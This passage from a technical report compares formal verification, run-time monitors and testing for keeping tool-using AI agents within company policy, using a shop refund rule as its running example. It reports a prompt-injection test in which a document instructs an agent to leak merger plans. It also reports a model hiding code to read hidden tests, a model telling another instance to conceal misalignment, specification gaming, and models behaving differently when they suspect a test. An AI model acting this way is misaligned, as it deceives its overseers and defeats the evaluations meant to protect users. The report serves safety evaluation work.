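| Cost per task without a guard | $0.32 | $0.37 | $0.97 |
| Cost per task with SOTERIA | $0.80 | $0.64 | $0.43 |

SOTERIA costs more in conversations because the model writes a new plan each time the customer replies. With Opus, planning took a median of 2.7 seconds per turn, on top of 1.6 seconds for the agent. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and there SOTERIA cut the cost by more than half. Preparing the specifications also took people a few hours for each benchmark.

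The Toolathlon figures also show that strict rules can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Without a guard, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks, but it broke a rule in 8 of those 13. With SOTERIA it completed only 8, all without a violation. An owner who doesn't mind the violations would prefer the unguarded agent.

The gain on the retail tasks is large partly because the unguarded agent did unusually badly. It often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human instead of acting. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), three other frontier models without a guard completed an average of 86.3% of the same 114 retail tasks. The comparable figure for Opus in He and colleagues' tests, ignoring violations, was 53.5%. He and colleagues set their models to low reasoning effort, which may explain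 much of the difference, so part of SOTERIA's advantage might disappear at a higher setting.

The advantage in task success over a good monitor is also uncertain. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three planning retries to save money. SOTERIA averaged 50.8% task success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. However, SOTERIA's conformance was 100% in all five runs, while AgentSpec's averaged 91%.

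### How much the verified plan contributes

He and colleagues also added SOTERIA's parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: task success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: task success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| Verified plan | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
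| Verified plan with sub-plans and monitor | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Verification and sub-plans together raised conformance by 6 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 4 points for Gemini 3 Flash. The monitor then added 20 and 42 points, respectively. Failed proofs can't explain most of the monitor's gain, at least for GPT-5.4-mini, because SOTERIA fully verified 65 of the 68 plans that this model wrote with sub-plans. The main cause must be that the agent didn't follow its plans. Dafny had proved only that any run that follows the plan keeps the rules, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that departs from the plan.

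In this configuration, the guarantee comes from checking each call at run time, not from the proof about the plan. The monitor would block the same forbidden calls even if the plan were unverified or missing. Design time still matters because people write and review the specifications then, and the monitor has nothing to enforce without them.

The plan should contribute by helping the agent finish the task, but the ablation doesn't isolate this effect. Most of the improvement in task success also came when the monitor was added, and He and colleagues did not test the monitor without a verified plan. That test would show how much the proof adds when the monitor already checks every call.

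The plan does more in two situations. One is when the rule is a liveness rule, which a monitor can't enforce just by blocking calls. For example, a Toolathlon specification requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and Dafny can prove that every path to completion includes that read. If the agent leaves the plan, SOTERIA can still detect the missing read at the end.

The other is SOTERIA's strict mode, which allows only the calls that a fully verified plan permits at its current state. In this mode the guarantee does come from design time, and SOTERIA runs no separate monitor for the specifications. This makes the agent less flexible. If a customer asks it to cancel one reservation and also look up another, strict mode may block the harmless lookup because the plan didn't include it. He and colleagues report no separate results for this mode.

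### Programs that contain the model

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the proof to the agent's own program. A planner model writes a program, also in Dafny, that calls other language models. Each call has a contract, a formal condition that its output must satisfy. A wrapper around the call samples an output from the model, tests it against the contract, and samples again if the output fails. If every attempt fails, the wrapper returns a fallback that the prover has already shown to satisfy the contract.

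The rest of the program can therefore rely on the contract whatever the model produces. The proof makes no assumption about the model's parameters, so SEVerA can then fine-tune the models inside the program to improve their performance without proving anything again. In the shop, a contract might require the next tool call to satisfy the refund rule, and the fallback might be a transfer to a human. Like Bloem's shield, the wrapper replaces a bad output with a safe one instead of just blocking it.

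For customer service tasks, Banerjee and colleagues used Agent-C's checker as the contract, so the guarantee for those tasks is only as good as Agent-C's. They report no violations and 52.6% task success on τ²-bench's airline tasks with Qwen3-8B, which they say is better than Agent-C with the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. A program can satisfy its specification and still be nearly useless, so SEVerA keeps several verified programs and returns the one that performs best on training examples.

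Other systems leave the agent's program unchanged and generate only the checks. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, IBM Research, 2025) describes a method that compiles a policy document into guard code for each tool before deployment. Each guard runs before its tool does. The paper demonstrates the method on the τ-bench airline tasks.

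Generated code can be wrong, so *interwhen* (2026) has a model write a formal specification of each rule, a checking program, and a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof is written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. For a refund rule, the program might be a function that runs before the tool that cancels an order and compares the original payment source with the proposed refund destination. The proof rules out a mistake in the function but not in the specification, which a language model also wrote.

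### Rules about where information came from

Some rules cannot be checked from the order of the calls alone. An agent may be allowed to email an outsider a summary based on public documents, but not one that draws on a confidential file and was influenced by an untrusted document, and the email call can look the same in both cases.

Palumbo and colleagues built a monitor for such rules, originally called the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems and now FORGE. It records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. The policy is in Datalog, a rule language from database research. In slightly simplified form, the email rule is:

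```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

This means FORGE blocks action *a* if the action sends something outside, depends on untrusted input, and depends on secret data. Two more pairs of rules pass the labels "tainted" and "has secret" along the arrows, so a summary of a secret file also counts as secret. A Datalog query over a finite set of facts always terminates with a single answer, so a solver timeout never leaves FORGE without one.

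FORGE adds an arrow wherever one event *may* have influenced another. It treats a model's message, for instance, as depending on everything earlier in the conversation, even parts the model ignored. Extra arrows can block legitimate actions, while a missing arrow can let a forbidden one through. The guarantee therefore assumes that FORGE records all the relevant events and intercepts every relevant action.

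In one test, a document contained instructions to send secret merger plans to an outside address. An agent with only a written warning sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them and still completed a legitimate email task every time. On τ²-bench, averaged over three models, FORGE raised the share of completed tasks from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for shop tasks. Median running time rose by less than 7% and cost by less than 4%.

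The trade-off was worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the data that an agent reads. FORGE reduced the attackers' success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter policy on information flow, the agent completed only 33.2%. The attacks that still succeeded don't necessarily contradict the guarantee, because AgentDojo measures whether the attacker achieved their goal, and they may do so through actions that the policy permits.

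*Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites a different headline result for the policy compiler, a rise in compliance from 48% to 93% with no violations in the monitored runs. The 93% can't measure conformance alone, which would be 100% if there were no violations, so it may also count whether the agent completed the task. The same paper describes AgentGuardian, which learns its access rules from recorded traces instead of taking them from a written policy. Learned rules can adapt to new kinds of attack, but they lack the guarantees of fixed ones.

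### Letting a process model choose the tools

The design by Rombach and colleagues at the German research center DFKI is the closest of these to the small automaton. A process model, a formal description of a procedure's steps and their permitted order, determines which activities are open to the agent at each point. The language model chooses among those activities and carries them out, but it can't add a step or skip a required one.

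This suits the regulated procedures that Rombach and colleagues have in mind. In a drug plant, for example, a process model could allow a remedy to be approved only after the investigation is complete, and only by someone other than the investigator. The agent would not have to remember either rule. Like Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor, the process model limits what the agent may do next and leaves the choice among the permitted actions to the agent.

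With this approach, engineers can establish more of the guarantee before the agent runs than they can in SOTERIA's guided mode, because they can examine every path through the process in advance. They still need software that withholds closed activities from the agent during the run. They also need to lay out the procedure beforehand, and if a request doesn't fit it, the agent's only permitted step may be to hand the case to a person.

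## The case for judging the deployed agent by its behavior

Engineers who build guarded agents still have to test them, because a proof about tool calls doesn't show whether customers get their refunds. Every task success figure in the previous section came from running an agent and grading the result, as did the evidence that SOTERIA's agents often departed from their verified plans. Since engineers have to run the agent anyway, people who hold that only observed behavior counts would rather learn from those runs whether it obeys the rules than rely on a proof's assumptions.

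A run exercises the whole system, including the parts that a proof leaves in the trusted base and the messages the agent writes. Suppose the shop agent submits a permitted refund but tells the customer that the money will arrive tomorrow, when it will take a week. The tool call breaks no specification, but anyone who knows the policy and reads the conversation can see the mistake.

Evaluators can also find harms that nobody thought to forbid. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI told METR about several incidents it had found by monitoring the model's use inside the company. In some, the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with its developers' intentions. A company writing formal rules for a coding agent could easily have overlooked the need to forbid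 such instructions.

Evaluators also don't need the world model that Dalrymple and colleagues require for a proof about harm, because they can test the agent with the real tools or a working copy. For example, they can let the agent issue a refund and check where the money went. If the customers are simulated, however, the test still relies on a model of people, often a crude one.

Tests are also easy to repeat. The shop can rerun the same tasks after it changes the model, the instructions or a tool. It can also use them to compare two agents built in completely different ways. This helps only if the tested runs resemble the ones that matter, there are enough of them, and the grading is sound.

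### Benchmarks, attacks and monitoring in use

The meaning of a result depends on who chose the runs. In a benchmark, the evaluator writes the tasks in advance, as Yao and colleagues did for the shop, and knows the right outcome of each. This makes grading easy and lets people compare agents, but the tasks may be more clear-cut than real requests.

In adversarial testing, often called red teaming, testers look for inputs that make the agent fail. The 17 tasks in which Kamath and colleagues had customers press for something forbidden are a small example. The 24% conformance on those tasks shows that a customer can cause a violation just by insisting. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary customers would see a violation, because most of them never demand anything forbidden.

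Monitoring in use means examining runs from the agent's real work. Unlike a run-time monitor, it doesn't block anything. These runs are real use, but any harm they reveal has already happened. Nobody wrote down the correct outcome beforehand, so a reviewer has to work out what the agent should have done in each conversation. For a shop, monitoring is most useful for checking whether the benchmark's failure rate was realistic.

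### Compliance tests checked by a solver

Compliance benchmarks take a lot of work to build because someone has to turn each rule in a manual into a check that a program can run. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this work with a program that takes a manual and a description of the available tools, and produces tasks together with checks on the agent's trace.

Their running example is a company manual for buying hardware. If an item is in stock, the agent should have a warehouse worker fetch it, and must not order one from a supplier. In one test, an employee asks for a Dell monitor that is in stock, so any trace with a call to `create_purchase_order` fails. MANTRA produces such a test in five steps:

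1. A language model, GPT-5.4, reads part of the manual and writes a request with specific names and quantities, along with the facts behind it.
2. It writes the checks, which state the calls that must occur, the calls that must not, and any required order.
3. In a separate step, it writes a small world model of the same passage, which lists the conditions for using each tool and what changes afterwards.
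4. The Z3 solver searches for traces of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the world model disagree.
5. A language model judges which of them is wrong and proposes a repair. Steps 4 and 5 repeat for up to five rounds.

Z3 searches for two kinds of disagreement between the checks and the world model. A trace might pass every check even though the world model forbids one of its calls, which suggests that the checks are too weak. For example, they might not rule out ordering a monitor that is in stock. If the world model permits a trace that fails exactly one check, that check may be too strict.

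This world model is far more modest than the one Dalrymple and colleagues want, since it covers a few passages of a manual and nobody assumes it is correct. The method works because two drafts are unlikely to contain the same mistake. However, the same language model wrote both drafts, so it could have misread the manual the same way twice. Anand and colleagues inspected every test that passed and found no such case.

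MANTRA generated 703 candidate tests in six domains, including the shop, airline and telecom domains of τ²-bench. Automatic validation accepted 297 of them, and the researchers discarded 12 of those after reading them. They also removed individual checks by hand, such as ones that required an exact delivery address and would have failed an agent for writing "United Kingdom" instead of "UK". The solver couldn't catch these checks because they didn't contradict the manual.

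The method failed completely on one rule. An airline safety manual advises against telling passengers about a bomb threat, and the agent had a tool for making announcements. A check forbidding all announcements would have been far too broad, and one forbidding a particular sentence would have been useless. Somebody has to read the announcement to tell whether it breaks the rule. A formal specification of tool calls would have the same problem, so this limit also applies to proofs.

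Anand and colleagues ran six mostly small or inexpensive models five times on each of the 285 tests. Of the 10,895 checks that failed, 58% failed because the agent never made a required call. Another 18% failed because the agent never made a call that an ordering rule referred to. Forbidden calls accounted for 20%, and calls in the wrong order for only 2%.

In one shop task, the customer wants to swap an item in an order that the agent is no longer allowed to modify. Qwen3.6, the best model overall, passed all five times because it looked up the customer, the order and the products, found the problem, and changed nothing. Two smaller models failed all five times because they looked up the order and immediately tried to modify it. A run-time monitor could have blocked that change, but the tests also revealed a habit of acting before looking things up, which the researchers think developers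 could train out of smaller models.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean record would be a remarkable coincidence, so evaluators rule out any value of p that would make the record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

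> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Clean runs, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Violations in 100,000 uses at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| 207 | 1.4% | 1,400 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

For any one model, SOTERIA's clean record on 207 tasks can't by itself rule out a violation rate of one in every 70 runs, or about 1.4%. A single failure would have raised that upper bound to about 2.3%. The true rate may well be zero, since the monitor blocks forbidden calls, but combining the test results with confidence in a proof requires a different calculation.

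Bounding the violation rate at 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a violation. This may be affordable, since the unguarded Opus agent in He and colleagues' tests cost $0.37 per shop task, which would put 300,000 runs at about $111,000. Finding 300,000 conversations that represent what customers ask for, and grading them all correctly, would be harder. Running 100 tasks 3,000 times each would produce the same number of runs but would mostly show how the agent handles those 100 tasks.

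When violations are common, a small test can show that an agent isn't good enough. If an agent breaks a rule in 30% of its runs, as the unguarded models in Kamath and colleagues' study did on ordinary airline tasks, the chance that ten independent runs are all free of violations is under 3%. Showing that violations are rare takes a very large test.

### Passing every time

Running the same task repeatedly measures how consistent an agent is, so τ-bench reports pass^k, the chance of passing all k attempts. Two agents can have the same 50% average over single runs but very different pass^5 scores. An agent that always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^5 of 50%, while an agent with an even chance on every task has a pass^5 of about 3%.

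Evaluators of coding models often report pass@k instead, which is the chance that *at least one* of k attempts succeeds. That suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works. A customer can't discard a failed attempt that sent a refund to the wrong card, so pass^k is the better measure for an agent that acts on real accounts.

Anand and colleagues' shop results include two models much like the two imaginary agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4, a small open-weight model, passed nearly the same share of single runs, 29.5% and 28.8%. Gemma 4 had a higher pass@5, 47.4% to Haiku's 40.4%. But Haiku passed all five attempts on 22.8% of the tasks, compared with 10.5% for Gemma 4. The margins of error overlap, so part of the difference could be chance.

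A high pass^k describes only the tasks in the test. Even if the agent passes all of them every time, the bound above still applies to its performance on new tasks, with n closer to the number of different tasks than to the number of runs.

### Very low failure rates

Engineers reached the limits of this kind of evidence decades ago, with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in about 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

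They allowed one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected wait falls to 1.32 years. Evaluators can speed up testing of the shop agent in a similar way, by running thousands of conversations in parallel. Each conversation takes minutes, but the shop doesn't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion.

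Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect after watching a program run for a time t₀ without failure. If the observer starts with no useful prior knowledge, the probability that it will survive a further time t is

> t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is thus only a 50% chance of another 1,000 without one, and a 90% chance of another 111. Other evidence could justify more confidence, but it would have to be very strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

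Testers also find the common faults first and miss the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

The operating records of a system with many copies in use can show very high reliability. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But those records accumulated after people had come to depend on the switches. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be scientifically justified before deployment. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, yet recognizes that such tests can hardly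 demonstrate extreme reliability.

These results are a problem for anyone who wants to certify an agent for a nuclear plant by testing alone. They matter less to the shop, which could learn a great deal from 10,000 representative runs without a failure. It would be harder to establish that the runs were representative.

### Faulty tests

The calculations above assume that each test is graded correctly. OpenAI found many that weren't when it audited SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public programming tasks from real software projects. The model writes a new feature, and the benchmark checks it with tests the model can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an older benchmark that was contaminated, meaning that models had seen some of its problems during training.

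In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249, or 34.1%. Neither count would include any broken tasks that the filter missed.

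Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed, while others checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. Some instructions also left out a requirement or pointed toward the wrong behavior. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so part of its score doesn't come from correctly solving well-posed problems.

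For compliance, tests that check too little are the greater danger, because nobody has a reason to look for a violation that a test missed, whereas developers whose agent wrongly fails a test have a reason to investigate and may find the error. Reviewers also seem to disagree most about this fault. The engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4% of all SWE-bench Pro tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review.

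OpenAI points out that such faults are now easier to find, because capable models can inspect instructions, tests and failed attempts in bulk. MANTRA's cross-checking is another partial remedy. Advocates of testing can fairly add that specifications may contain the same faults, and that tests at least leave traces that someone can read and grade again.

### How cheating affects a score

Even with sound tasks, evaluators can disagree about what counts as success. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent program. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate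 submissions to reveal information about tests it wasn't supposed to see.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of METR's tasks |

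The same model produced all of these results. METR didn't consider any of them a robust measurement of what the model can do.

An evaluator measuring compliance has an easier choice. If the rules forbid reading hidden tests, a run in which the model reads them is a violation, however good its answer. Reporting compliance and task success separately removes most of the ambiguity, but the evaluator still has to notice the violation. METR says its result depends heavily on which cheating attempts it detected, and an undetected one would count as an honest success under any scoring rule.

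How much an agent cheats also depends on how the evaluator runs the test. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited flaws in their tasks slightly more often when they had more room to reason, though the size of the effect varied greatly between models. A shop that wants to know how its agent will behave should therefore test it with the same instructions and reasoning settings that customers will get.

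METR's evaluation also shows how much outside evaluators depend on the developer. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Models that recognize a test

If a model can recognize tests and behaves well only during them, a clean test record is misleading, however long it is. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models recognize tests. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, then asked each model questions such as whether an interaction was for practical use or for assessment.

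Their score is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each commercial developer did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which the best score was 0.83 overall but 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, which are the most relevant to this report.

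These figures measure what models can do when asked directly. A model processing a refund might never consider whether it is being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models mentioned a test in fewer than 5% of their reasoning transcripts under every condition. The rate can be much higher in tests of a model's values. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

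A model's failure to mention that it is being tested isn't good evidence that it hasn't noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones by the internal activity of six open-weight models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognized a test. The internal signal for a prompt barely helped predict whether the model would mention a test.

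Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported an experiment that altered statements about being tested in models' written reasoning. The models took fewer covert actions, such as concealing a broken rule, when the reasoning described the situation as a test, and more when it didn't. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a newer study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behavior. Still, Heidari and colleagues recount that one evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

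Researchers have two main ways to reduce the effect, and the first is to alter the model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Adjusting activations requires access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents its model from a provider doesn't have.

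The other approach is to make tests out of real use. OpenAI researchers take a real conversation, delete the last response and have a new model write a replacement. When Li and colleagues used this technique to replace up to nine messages, the models' judgments still depended on which developer's model had written the original conversation. The technique is also awkward for agents, because a customer's later replies and the database's contents depend on what the original agent did.

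For an ordinary rule about refunds, these doubts weaken a passing result more than a failing one. If an agent breaks the rule when it might suspect a test, there is little reason to expect it to behave better with customers. The exception is a model that breaks rules in a test because it concludes that nothing there has real consequences, a possibility Li and colleagues also raise.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehavior reassuring in one respect, since it suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems, but it is concerned about what happens as models improve. If later models misbehave much less, they may be better behaved or may have learned to evade detection. METR thinks evaluators cannot tell which from a traditional pre-release test, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

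### Attackers who adapt

An upper bound from random runs means little against someone who is looking for the worst run, such as a fraudster who studies the shop agent, because that person deliberately creates a new environment. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody could predict it for one environment from tests in another.

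Attackers can also retry. If each attempt to obtain a forbidden refund succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker needs only one success in k attempts (pass@k), so the shop's agent has to refuse correctly in all k (the equivalent of pass^k). Real attackers do better than this because they learn from their failures.

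Evaluators can respond by giving red teams the same advantages attackers have: repeated attempts, knowledge of the defenses, and permission to change tactics after each failure. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. If the red team fails, the result shows roughly how much effort a break-in takes for people with its skills, but doesn't give a failure rate for attackers in general. For rules about tool calls, a run-time monitor has a clear advantage because its guarantee already covers hostile customers. A red team can still look for faults in the monitor's trusted base and test rules that nobody has formalized, such as the one about bomb threats.

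### When the model changes

A test result applies to the system the evaluator tested. If a provider replaces the model, the old record becomes weaker evidence, and there is no accepted way to calculate how much weaker. Even repairing a fault weakens the record. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault with no limit on the harm it does, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program seems to be to run it for a long time again.

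A provider's good history gives only a little assurance about its next update. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that it will succeed next time as (n + 1)/(n + 2). So if ten updates in a row have left the shop agent compliant, the chance that the next update will also leave it compliant is 11/12, or about 92%. Even this estimate assumes that the new update is like the earlier ones, which is doubtful when a provider releases a substantially different model.

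Advocates of evaluation answer that repeating a test takes much less work than writing it. The shop can keep its tasks and run them all before it accepts a new model, then release the new version to a few customers first and compare its record with the old version's. This will reveal a large drop in conformance quickly, but a rise from one violation in 100,000 runs to three in 100,000 would take another few hundred thousand runs to detect. The shop also needs to replace some tasks over time, since a model that has seen them in training may pass them without being more reliable with customers.

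## Whether a legal duty can be written as a formal rule

A run-time monitor can block a forbidden refund only if someone has already written the shop's refund rule in a form that a program can check. Automated compliance tests also need the rule in that form, but a human grader can judge a finished run without a formal rule.

Writing a legal duty as a formal rule usually takes two translations. Lawyers or managers turn the law into a company policy, and engineers turn the policy into specifications. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, requires companies to protect personal data with "appropriate" measures, considering the risk, the cost and the state of the art. A shop might try to meet this duty with a procedure like the one in τ-bench, where customers identify themselves by email address or by name and zip code. Engineers can formalize that procedure almost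 word for word. But a customer's former partner probably knows her email address and zip code, so a court could find that the procedure is inadequate and the shop broke the law, even if the shop has a valid proof that its agent always follows the procedure.

### Why legal language resists formalization

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. A general term like "vehicle" has a core of settled cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, a feature of language Hart called open texture. Careful drafting can't remove the fringe because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts.

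The shop's policy has open texture too. A customer may cancel a pending order for one of two reasons, "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake". One simulated customer in Kamath and colleagues' tests wants to cancel an order for sneakers and an espresso machine because she found a better price elsewhere. She still needs an espresso machine, but not the one she ordered. The formula that He and colleagues wrote for SOTERIA checks only that the reason in the cancellation call is one of the two permitted phrases. The language model still has to answer the hard question of whether either phrase fits.

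Standards such as "appropriate" and "proportionate" are harder still to formalize, because they require someone to weigh several considerations in each case. An engineer can replace the standard with a fixed threshold, which will be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Or a person can supply the judgment as an input. This keeps the law's meaning, but the guarantee then covers only what the program does with that judgment.

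Cross-references are another difficulty in writing a statute as formal rules. Under section 1 of the British Nationality Act 1981, a person born in the United Kingdom is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a citizen or settled there. A programmer who translated that sentence alone would get many cases wrong, because section 50, as originally passed, recognized a man as the father only of his legitimate children, subject to another section about children whose parents married later.

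Marek Sergot and colleagues showed in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986) that a program could handle much of this complexity. They wrote the Act's provisions as logical rules, roughly like this:

> X is a British citizen if X was born in the UK on date D, D is not before the Act took effect, and on date D a parent of X was a British citizen or settled in the UK.

Other rules define terms such as "parent", and the program chains the rules to reach a conclusion. The Act suited this approach because much of it defines a person's status by dates, places and family relationships. It also requires applicants for naturalization to be of "good character". A program can list this condition, but a person has to decide whether an applicant meets it.

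The Act also presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK has a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If someone later identifies the parents, that conclusion may have to be withdrawn. In ordinary logic, a new fact never invalidates a conclusion that already follows, so to represent such exceptions programmers need a logic with defaults that later evidence can override.

To find out whether competent readers would translate the same law into the same rules, Alice Witt and colleagues had legally trained participants separately encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act. The encodings differed. Technical checks of the code made them more alike, but the participants still had trouble with ambiguous sentences and links to other provisions. Witt and colleagues concluded that lawyers could settle many of these difficulties, but that some depend on facts nobody can know in advance.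 If two encodings give different results for the same case, at least one is wrong, and a theorem prover can't determine which.

### The gift-card condition, case by case

The shop's refund rule is short enough to compare with its translation directly. The policy requires a refund to go to "the original payment method, or an existing gift card". Kamath and colleagues print this condition for it:

```
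state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
  || contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

They call it a "faithful formal translation" of the policy. He et al. formalized refunds differently, with a rule that requires the payment method to come from the customer's profile or the order itself. They worked from the τ²-Bench version of the shop, whose policy may be worded differently.

Suppose Mia Garcia, who paid by credit card and also has a PayPal account, returns her order. The three versions of the rule treat possible destinations for her refund as follows:

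| Destination | Policy text | Agent-C's condition | SOTERIA's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The credit card she paid with | allows | allows | allows |
| Her own PayPal account | forbids | forbids | allows |
| A gift card in her profile, if she has one | allows | allows | allows |
| A gift card number that doesn't exist | forbids | allows | forbids |
| Another customer's gift card | forbids, on the natural reading | allows | forbids |

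The last row depends on the word "existing", because the policy doesn't say where a gift card has to exist. Kamath and colleagues explain the phrase as a gift card in the user's account, which is surely what the shop meant. But a programmer who took the policy literally might check only that the shop had issued the card, and another customer's card would pass that check.

Agent-C's condition alone would allow the refunds in the last two rows, and the shop's other rules wouldn't block them. One rule requires the agent to record the customer's approval, but a customer who asks for a fraudulent refund will approve it. Another requires the order to belong to the identified customer, but that doesn't establish who owns the card. The refunds fail only because the shop's tools check that the payment ID is in the customer's profile. Agent-C's condition and that check together match the policy in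 all five rows. The check is therefore part of the trusted base, and an engineer who reused the condition with tools that lack the check would lose this protection.

SOTERIA's rule has a gap in the second row, and checking Mia's profile doesn't close it because her PayPal account is listed there. Unless the return tool also checks how she paid, the refund would go through, and the monitor would record no violation. A benchmark that compares the final database with the expected one could still mark the run as failed.

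The gap in Agent-C's condition would be easy to close. The system already has a function, `payment_method_works`, that reports whether the customer has a given payment method and can use it. However, the instructions for writing specifications reserve it for exchanges and for changes to the items in a pending order. A repaired condition would apply it to gift cards too:

```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
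  || (contains(payment, "gift_card")
      && state(payment_method_works(order_id, payment)) == true)
```

The hostile tests could not have exposed this gap, because both tests of the refund rule involve a PayPal account. Two other tests involve a gift card that isn't in the customer's account, but in those the customer wants to use it to pay for an order.

The other half of the condition contains an interpretation that is easier to miss, because it sits in the definition of a function and a manager who read only the rule would not see it. `payment_method_same` compares the proposed destination with the *last* payment method on the order, while the policy refers to the *original* one. Suppose Mia buys a lamp with her credit card, then switches the payment to PayPal before the lamp ships, and the shop refunds her credit card. If she returns the lamp after delivery, the policy, read literally,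 would send the money to her credit card a second time. Agent-C's condition sends it to PayPal, which is more sensible.

The same function might fail after the customer changes the items in an order and pays any price difference by a method she chooses. If the database records this as the order's last payment, Mia could pay a $20 difference through PayPal and later have the whole refund sent there.

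### Formulas that are too loose or too strict

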